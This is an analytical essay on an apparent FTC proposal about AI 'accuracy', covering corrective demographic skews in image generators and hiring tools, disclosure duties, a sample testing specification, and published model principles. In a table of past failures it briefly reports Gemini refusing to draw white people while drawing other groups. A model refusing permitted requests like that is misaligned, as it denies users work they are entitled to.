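Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints an FTC warning that a company might deceive consumers by steering its outputs to satisfy Colorado's revised act. The FTC fears that companies will distort accurate results to avoid liability for differences between groups. It argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so complying with the state act would be no defence. It also thinks the revised act "poses many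 of the same concerns" as the original. It is hard to see why, since the new duties to give notices and correct facts don't require anyone to change a score.

A company could avoid the charge by disclosing its aim, so the draft doesn't ban corrective skews. The notice would have to be clear and conspicuous. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and a notice that users see once and can later find only in the small print probably wouldn't be either. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. An image generator that displayed "shows equal numbers of men and women unless you specify" next to the prompt box would have a good chance of complying.

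This may be a stricter standard than the one in the purchasing rules. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, which a federal buyer could regard as readily accessible. But most Grok users will never look for it, so the FTC could decide that they hadn't been told.

### Who needs to know?

The strongest argument for the draft is that users can't discover most steering, while the company knows about it and can easily disclose it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls this a genuine consumer protection concern. He argues that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its objectives differ materially from those they reasonably expect. However, he thinks other parts of the draft depart from the FTC's established approach.

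*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy institute FDD, adds evidence that people rely on AI answers. It cites Pew Research Center surveys and studies in which about half of US adults used chatbots, and people who saw an AI summary in a search engine clicked on its sources only 1% of the time. FDD's main worry is foreign propaganda that gets into training data, but its argument for telling users about hidden influences applies equally to a developer's own choices, such as DALL-E 3's unannounced rule on descent. A notice would have told a user who asked for a Renaissance crowd why the people in it looked as they did.

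Free speech groups object to the government judging accuracy at all. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough, and that the draft's vagueness would let officials put informal pressure on developers. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said the government may not correct the balance of views on private platforms. The ACLU argues that developers make similar editorial choices when they decide what a model should say. It expects even a disclosure rule to face difficulties, because courts have struck down laws that required companies to state their policies on contested political subjects.

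The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research institute, largely agrees about speech, but it accepts in its comments that the FTC can act against false factual claims in advertising. That leaves room for a narrower policy. If a company advertises that it never adjusts the race or sex of people in its pictures, but it does, the FTC can challenge the advert without deciding how many engineers should be women.

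ICLE doubts that the leading companies have promised enough for the draft to apply to them. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's terms tell users not to rely on an answer without checking it. These warnings show that the companies didn't promise perfection. But the FTC is objecting to deliberate choices, and a warning about mistakes doesn't tell customers about any deliberate steering.

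ICLE also expects competition to discipline companies, and points out that Google quickly changed its chatbot after public criticism. Competition works well when anyone can see the fault, as with the historical pictures, but less well for a shift from 10 to 40 women in every 100 engineers, which few customers would notice.

Civil rights groups have a different complaint. In a letter, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The ACLU distinguishes speech from conduct. It argues that a tool that helps decide who gets a job is part of a decision, and that governments have regulated discrimination in such decisions for decades. It adds that the FTC offers no evidence that reasonable consumers expect AI tools to ignore discrimination law. This is persuasive for hiring, where most employers presumably want software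 that doesn't expose them to lawsuits.

The draft's weakest part is its claim to override state law. A federal law can displace a state law without saying so if it is impossible to obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. Under the FTC's own remedy, a company could obey both laws by following Colorado's and telling its customers what it had changed. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a note for the law firm's clients, therefore suggests checking whether disclosures explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy.

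Disclosing a correction can remove the deception without making the correction legal. In hiring, disclosure also carries a legal risk that it doesn't carry for pictures. A supplier that tells employers it added four points to every woman's score has been honest with its customers, but it has also given rejected men excellent evidence for a lawsuit under Title VII.

### Accurate about what?

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for AI systems. The criticism is fair for some requests but not all.

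The first woman in the US Senate was Rebecca Felton. A developer might think it unjust that Black women had no chance of being first, and train a model to name a Black woman when users ask who was. That answer would be false and would mislead users who trusted it. The FTC's example of correcting injustices "in the facts" fits this case well. Both the FTC and a supporter of corrective skews could condemn the false answer, because a correct history of the Senate doesn't endorse the exclusion it records.

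A request for a picture of an engineer has no single right answer, so accuracy can be judged only across many pictures and against a chosen reference distribution. Suppose a generator shows women in 4 of every 100 pictures, close to what Gupta and Brown found for several models. If its developer raises the number to 16, the pictures match the US engineering workforce, so deliberate steering has made them more accurate by that standard. Raising the number to 40 makes them less accurate by the same standard but brings them closer to an even split.

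The draft could treat these cases strangely. The original 4 women would count as a technical limitation, which the FTC excuses, while the developer who chose 16 would at least have to show that customers expected the workforce to be the standard. The FTC's baseline is what a reasonable customer expects rather than the truth. Surveys could measure those expectations, but expectations may vary between people and can change. Once a company prominently announces that it shows equal numbers of men and women, its customers should expect equal numbers, so the company can partly choose the baseline by which the FTC will judge it.

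Hiring software does make predictions that can be right or wrong, but it may predict the wrong thing. The engineering firm's old files cover 70 men and 30 women, of whom managers hired 28 men and 6 women. Suppose 28 men and 12 women would have done the job well, including everyone the managers hired. The managers therefore overlooked six capable women. One version of the software reproduces the managers' decisions exactly, and a corrected version also selects those six women.

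| Software | Agrees with the managers' decisions | Correct about who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 100 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Corrected | 94 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The correction lowers accuracy by six percentage points when measured against the files, but raises it by six when measured against ability. If the managers were right about the six women, however, the uncorrected software would be perfect by both measures and the correction would introduce six errors. The files can't show whether the managers were right, because the firm never saw the rejected women work. It would need other evidence, such as whether the women it hired outperformed men with the same scores.

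*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, by the consumer law group NCLC, rejects the FTC's assumption that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. The table shows how NCLC can be right, but also that this depends on the facts of each case. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively. The algorithm may have correctly predicted who would pursue a job, but that is a poor guide to who is qualified for it.

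The supplier's advertising also matters. A supplier can truthfully say that the uncorrected software "predicts which applicants your managers would have chosen". Claiming that it "finds the best engineers" may be untruthful if the supplier knows that the managers underrated women and doesn't mention it. By the FTC's own reasoning about omissions, a supplier could deceive an employer by leaving the data uncorrected.

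## Writing the target down and testing whether it is met

A company can't tell its users about a correction until it has decided what the correction should do. Google's aim for Gemini, "a range of people", was too vague to test. A written specification avoids this problem, at least for a narrow case. The case here is the sex of the person an image generator shows when a user enters a prompt such as "a surgeon".

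### Why a single picture can't fail

One picture of a female surgeon is neither right nor wrong. If the target is 50 women in 100, a set of pictures can meet it or miss it, but no single picture can. This causes trouble in training, because developers often score outputs one at a time. Suppose a scoring model gives pictures of female surgeons W points on average and pictures of male surgeons M points. If the generator draws women in a share p of its pictures, its average score is

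p × W + (1 − p) × M.

When each output is scored separately, the average score is a straight line in p, the share of outputs that show women. The average is therefore highest when every output shows whichever gender scores higher, even if the difference is slight. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model stops the trained model short of that extreme, but not at any particular target. To make an even split the best result, developers have to score whole batches, for example by how far the share of women in each batch is from 50%.

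There is some evidence that the ordinary training that turns a base model into an assistant narrows what the model produces. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, before and after this training, with the answers of people in Japan, the US and Germany. It used a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. For Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for American answers and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, about half the trained model's distance from either.

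The distance grew for all five base models on these questions, and the trained models concentrated on fewer answers. Sorensen and colleagues still call the narrowing a hypothesis that needs larger experiments. The models are old and answered in text, so the result is only a reason to check whether image generators narrow the same way.

### A specification for pictures of people at work

The hypothetical specification below covers the sex of people in pictures and, for simplicity, includes only two sexes. Race and age would each need their own specification.

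| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rule applies when a user asks for a person in a present-day occupation and leaves the person's sex open. It does not apply to named people, historical settings, particular real groups or edits of an existing picture. |
| Default target | The generator shows 50 women in every 100 pictures, for each occupation separately. |
| Tolerance band | Between 40 and 60 women in 100 is acceptable. The developer tests 1,000 pictures per occupation, and the whole 95% interval must lie inside the band. |
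| Override | Users can state a sex or set a different share. The system treats a request for men exactly as it treats a request for women. |
| Disclosure | A line next to the prompt box states the default. Users can see any words the system adds to their request. The company publishes its reasons and test results. |
| Review | A named team repeats the tests for every new version of the model. An outside panel must approve any change to the target. |

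Smith and colleagues ask anyone who sets a target to explain why they chose it and what its drawbacks are. The default here is an even split between men and women, because it requires no workforce statistics and is close to the population of most countries. The drawback is that anyone who takes the pictures as a guide to the profession will overestimate the share of women among engineers and underestimate it among obstetricians. Critics who prefer the workforce as the baseline can still object, but they now have a specific number and a stated reason to respond to.

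The words "for each occupation separately" matter because a generator that drew only male engineers and only female nurses could show 50% women overall.

Many failures of earlier image generators would have violated one of these clauses. Some of those failures concerned race, so the table assumes an equivalent specification for race.

| Failure | Clause that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in the German army of the Second World War | Scope |
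| Gemini refused to draw white people but drew other groups | Override |
| DALL-E 3's instructions listed both "Caucasian" and "White", which would have given white people two shares | Default target, because shares written as numbers would have exposed the duplication |
| The generator in GPT-4o drew 21% women overall, but most prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women | Default target, because it applies to each occupation |
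| A rule that adds "female" to a third of requests overshoots when a new model already draws more women | Review, because the team repeats the tests |
| OpenAI apparently replaced the world's population with equal shares as its baseline, without announcing it | Disclosure and review |
| Imagen 3 made 86% of the women look younger than 35 | None |

The last row shows a fault that a rule about sex alone can miss. Smith and colleagues warn that a developer can reach an even split and still serve a group badly. The developer could catch this fault with a separate rule for age, but couldn't tell from any list of shares that the women look decorative while the men look busy. That would require people to examine the pictures, preferably including women who do the jobs shown.

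### A target is not a pass mark

Much research on image generators only states an ideal and measures how far the pictures are from it. Smith and colleagues call this "target fairness" and distinguish it from "threshold fairness", which also requires a rule for how much deviation is acceptable. In their survey, only two works clearly met the stricter standard. In several others, researchers trained a model towards a target but never specified how close it had to get.

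A target alone is enough for exploring a problem or comparing two models, but a developer needs a pass mark before it claims that a generator is fair or ready for release. Without one, any reduction in the gap can look like success. A company that raised the share of women among the engineers in its generator's outputs from 4% to 12% could truthfully say it had tripled that share, while still being far from its target of 50%.

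Smith and colleagues also want the pass mark to allow for chance. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share is

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of pictures).

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of surgeons and counts 41 women. That share is inside the target band of 40% to 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 51%. The generator's long-run share could easily be 35%, so the tester can't certify a pass. If the tester generates 1,000 pictures and counts 460 women, the interval runs from about 43% to 49%, which is entirely inside the band, and the generator passes.

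A common significance test would reverse these verdicts, because it checks only whether the result differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. The tester would report no significant bias for 41 in 100, where the interval includes 50%, but would report a bias for 460 in 1,000, where it doesn't. Such a test favors a developer who collects too few pictures, because a small sample rarely shows a significant difference. The specification instead requires the developer to show that the generator is inside the band.

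With 100 pictures, only a count of exactly 50 women gives an interval inside the band, and a perfectly balanced generator would produce that count only about 8% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, any count from 431 to 569 passes. A balanced generator would almost never fail, while one whose true share was 40% would pass only about one time in 40. A developer who kept repeating a failed test would eventually pass by luck, so developers should fix the number of pictures in advance and publish every attempt.

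The interval allows for chance but not for labeling mistakes. Suppose the software that labels the pictures mistakes one man in ten for a woman and makes no mistakes about women. If it counts 460 women in 1,000 pictures, only 400 of those are women, and the other 60 are men. The generator would then have failed, because the interval around 400 extends well below the band. A tester should therefore have people check a sample of the labels. The 1,000 pictures should also come from prompts with many wordings, since the commercial systems in Balestri's audit produced very different shares of women for "someone" and "a human being".

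### Testing where the correction must stay off

A crude generator could pass all of these tests by adding "female" to half of all requests, but it would then draw women among the signers of the Declaration of Independence. Good results on one set of cases don't show which rule produced them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of language models that make decisions for organisations, found a similar problem in one domain, where models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's own way of deciding.

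The developer therefore needs another set of prompts on which the correction must have no effect. It should include requests that state a sex, such as "a male nurse", as well as named people, real groups and historical scenes. Pairs of similar requests are especially useful, such as "a surgeon", which falls under the rule, and "a surgeon in a London hospital in 1850", which does not.

If a user asks for a male nurse and gets a woman, that single picture is a mistake, and a tester can simply count such mistakes. The tester must also count refusals. A test that labelled only finished pictures would have missed Gemini's refusals to draw white people.

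If 300 prompts produce no mistakes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate may still be too high for a popular product, since it would mean 10,000 wrong pictures in every million such requests. The tester should also run each prompt with the correction switched off to see how many mistakes the correction adds, because image generators make historical mistakes even without any instruction about diversity.

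A generator should have to pass both tests, because switching the correction off would make it easy to pass the test on historical and specific prompts, and adding "female" to every prompt would help it pass the test on surgeons. Some prompts will remain disputed, such as a request for a medieval market that mentions no country. The company should publish how it classified them so that others can disagree.

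### Letting users declare the target

Nizam and Davis built a system that lets the user set the default. A language model, GPT-4o, returns the demographic make-up of the occupation in the request, with sources and a confidence score. In the paper's illustration, doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. After the user chooses a target, the system writes a more specific prompt for each group and divides the pictures among these prompts in the target proportions. For example, 50 pictures split equally among five groups would give ten per group.

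Afterwards, software finds each face, measures its colour and assigns it to one of six skin types, which Nizam and Davis mostly combine into light, medium and dark. They measure the distance from the target by

error = sum over groups of (observed share − target share)².

Suppose the target is a third each for light, medium and dark skin, and the pictures show 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are about 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233, and their squares add up to an error of 0.127. If the shares were 46%, 32% and 22%, the error would be 0.029. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones, but it removes the sign, so the error doesn't show which groups are overrepresented.

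They tested 36 prompts, 30 of them for occupations, and generated 50 pictures for each prompt and setting. On their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion, the average error for occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030 when they aimed for equal shares. It fell from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo and from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Before the correction, at least 69% of the people in high-status jobs such as judge had light skin, and fewer than 2% had dark skin. Those shares imply an error of at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.179. The direction of the change is still clear, because the share with dark skin rose to 30%.

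Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, did worse than no correction at all, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. For low-status jobs such as janitor, 92.9% of the people EntiGen produced had dark skin, against a target of a third. Nizam and Davis explain that people who write captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so the model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin. Fair Diffusion reduced the average error but increased it for low-status jobs, because the original model already drew many dark-skinned people in those jobs and the correction added more. A developer with a declared target can see that this is overcorrection, while one who looked only for "more diversity" might count it as a success.

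The remaining six prompts included "a smiling person", for which more than 80% of the original pictures showed light skin, and "a person suspected of a crime", for which the pictures leaned towards dark skin. Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records as the target for suspects because such records partly reflect policing, and aimed for equal shares of the six skin types instead. For the crime prompts, each type came within two percentage points of its target.

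The main weakness is that the system sets targets for occupations by race but measures the results by skin tone. Equal numbers of White, Black and Asian people may not produce equal numbers of light, medium and dark faces. In a deliberately extreme test with a target of 80% Black, 43 of the 50 pictures showed the darkest of the six skin types, and none showed the next two darkest. The system moved strongly in the requested direction, but it apparently drew Black people with almost no variety in skin colour, which a count by race would not have revealed.

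Nizam and Davis also set no pass mark. With 50 pictures and a target of a third, the margin of error can be as large as 13 points either way, so the test couldn't show that any one occupation was within ten points of its target. They didn't check whether a description such as "Black" also changed the person's clothes, expression or surroundings. If GPT-4o finds a wrong statistic, the system will use it as the target, although a user can look up the source.

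### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers have begun to publish general principles for how their models should behave, and these are relevant to parts of the specification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Users can change most defaults, but nobody outside the company can override a "root" rule. Under a root rule on fairness in the October 2025 version, the model must not prefer anyone because of demographic details or protected traits when it helps with decisions, "unless legally or contextually required". In one example, Mike and Maria submit the same mathematical proof, and the model must give both the same mark.

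The baseline for decisions is therefore identical treatment. Giving every woman who applies for a job four extra points would normally violate the rule, although the phrase "contextually required" leaves some room for argument. Under the rule, the model also should not avoid facts about group differences, such as average test scores by ethnicity. When a user asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action, OpenAI wants it to present the arguments on both sides without taking one.

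None of this determines how many surgeons in pictures should be women. Identical treatment is a clear standard for Mike and Maria because both handed in a proof, but a request for "a surgeon" involves no candidates to treat alike. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in that year's August update to the Model Spec, and fairness isn't among them.

The distinction between kinds of default is more useful for the specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, such as objectivity, but context can override others. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. A default share of women should also give way to context. Someone who asks for the crew of a German submarine in 1943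 hasn't explicitly asked for men, but the context implies an all-male crew.

OpenAI also argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". People couldn't tell this about the generator whose pictures of unspecified people were 93.7% women, because nobody outside Google knew what share it was aiming for. OpenAI promises to be more open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, such as those made through system messages. DALL-E 3's unannounced rule on descent was such a change. But the company's own staff approve changes to the Model Spec, so the outside panel in the specification would go further than OpenAI's process. The test suite that OpenAI released with its explanation uses a small number of examples to cover many rules. A few examples can be enough to detect that Maria got a lower mark, but are too few to establish that only 4% of engineers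 are women.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It lists values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "protection of vulnerable groups". A corrective skew can bring these two values into conflict, as when a hiring tool helps a disadvantaged group by treating one applicant differently from another.

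Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. By that reasoning, a developer bears more responsibility for a model's default than for a user's decision to override it. If a user asks for a story about an engineer and doesn't mention sex, the model chooses the engineer's sex, so the developer should be able to explain the pattern of those choices across many stories.

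The constitution's honesty rules lead to a similar distinction. They forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis, but they apply only to sincere claims, and a story about a female engineer isn't a claim that most engineers are women. An answer about the number of women in engineering is a sincere claim, so a correction that changed the number would break the rules. Thousands of stories with the same skew are harder to classify. Anthropic recognises that even slight nudges from Claude could affect society because it talks to so many people, which is a reason to examine the whole distribution even if each story is harmless.

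### When people dispute the baseline

Some people will reject the 50% default however carefully the company tests it. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values, and Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of it that are alternatives to a single answer. An "Overton" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, a "steerable" model adopts a perspective the user chooses, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

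One declared default is the simplest policy and the easiest to test, but it leaves the choice with the company.

In the steerable approach, the user chooses the target, as in the system that Nizam and Davis built. This suits a designer who knows what a set of pictures is for, but works less well for someone who wants a picture of a surgeon for a birthday card and has no opinion about what share each group should have. The company must also decide which requests to allow, since a user could set a target of zero for a group. Sorensen and colleagues add that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe, which seems to have happened in the test with 80% Black people, where skin colour was nearly uniform.

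National defaults, similar to what OpenAI has said it eventually wants, would avoid applying an American baseline to users in other countries, but they require a rule for travellers and for a user in Oslo who wants pictures for a school in Lagos. If the baseline is each country's workforce, they would also reproduce that country's existing inequalities. If the baseline is an even split between the sexes, there is little reason to vary it by country.

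The system could ask the user instead. If someone orders 200 pictures for a textbook, the system should ask about the mix, because the answer takes a few seconds and affects the whole book. Asking before every picture would become tiresome. Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid unnecessary clarifying questions during simple tasks.

Under the Overton approach, a model shows several answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible views, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another model to summarise their answers. An image generator can similarly show four pictures of surgeons at once. If it draws each surgeon independently with a 50% chance of a woman, all four will be of the same sex one time in eight. The developer can prevent this by having it draw two women and two men,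 which also lets the user see the mix and pick a picture. For questions with longer answers, the difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable. If the developer includes too many, it gives weak claims the same standing as well-supported ones.

Finally, the company could leave the output uncorrected and disclose the skew, for instance in a notice that the generator shows about 4 women in every 100 engineers. This is honest and avoids choosing a target. But the company would knowingly show a smaller share of women than the profession has, and possibly a smaller share than its training data has.

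For the sex of people in ordinary pictures, the best combination seems to be a declared default, an easy override and several pictures at a time. It works without any action from the user, and people who dislike the default lose little. The target can also be a compromise. Nizam and Davis tested a setting halfway between the occupational statistics and equal shares. For US engineers, 16% of whom are women, the target would be 33%. The midpoint has no deeper justification, but people who can't agree on a principle may accept it.

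### Whose views would the population's views be?

A company that tries to match what "the population" wants, known as the distributional approach, still has to choose a population. Sorensen and colleagues point this out and ask who that population would be for a general system such as ChatGPT. A company can make the choice implicitly when it picks a test. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks. OpinionQA compares a model with Americans, while GlobalOpinionQA uses surveys from many countries, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

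Suppose a generator has users in two countries, and the company surveys people in both on whether they favour equal shares. In the smaller country, which has 100 million people, 60% are in favour, and in the larger, which has 300 million, 30% are. The smaller country supplies three-quarters of the users, and its users hold the same views as the rest of its population.

| How the company counts | Support for equal shares |
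|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 37.5% |
| Each country counts equally | 45% |
| Every user counts equally | 52.5% |

The same survey answers lead to equal shares losing if the company counts people or countries, and winning if it counts users. Counting users has some appeal because they see the pictures, but it leaves out people who can't afford the product or who appear in its pictures without using it.

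The company would also need a rule for combining opinions. Sorensen and colleagues describe tests that model each member of a jury separately and then combine their ratings. Say three jurors rate one target 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 5, but a company that wants to protect whoever is least satisfied would choose the second, whose lowest rating is 5 instead of 1. The average hides the most important objection if the juror who gave the 1 belongs to the group that the pictures misrepresent.
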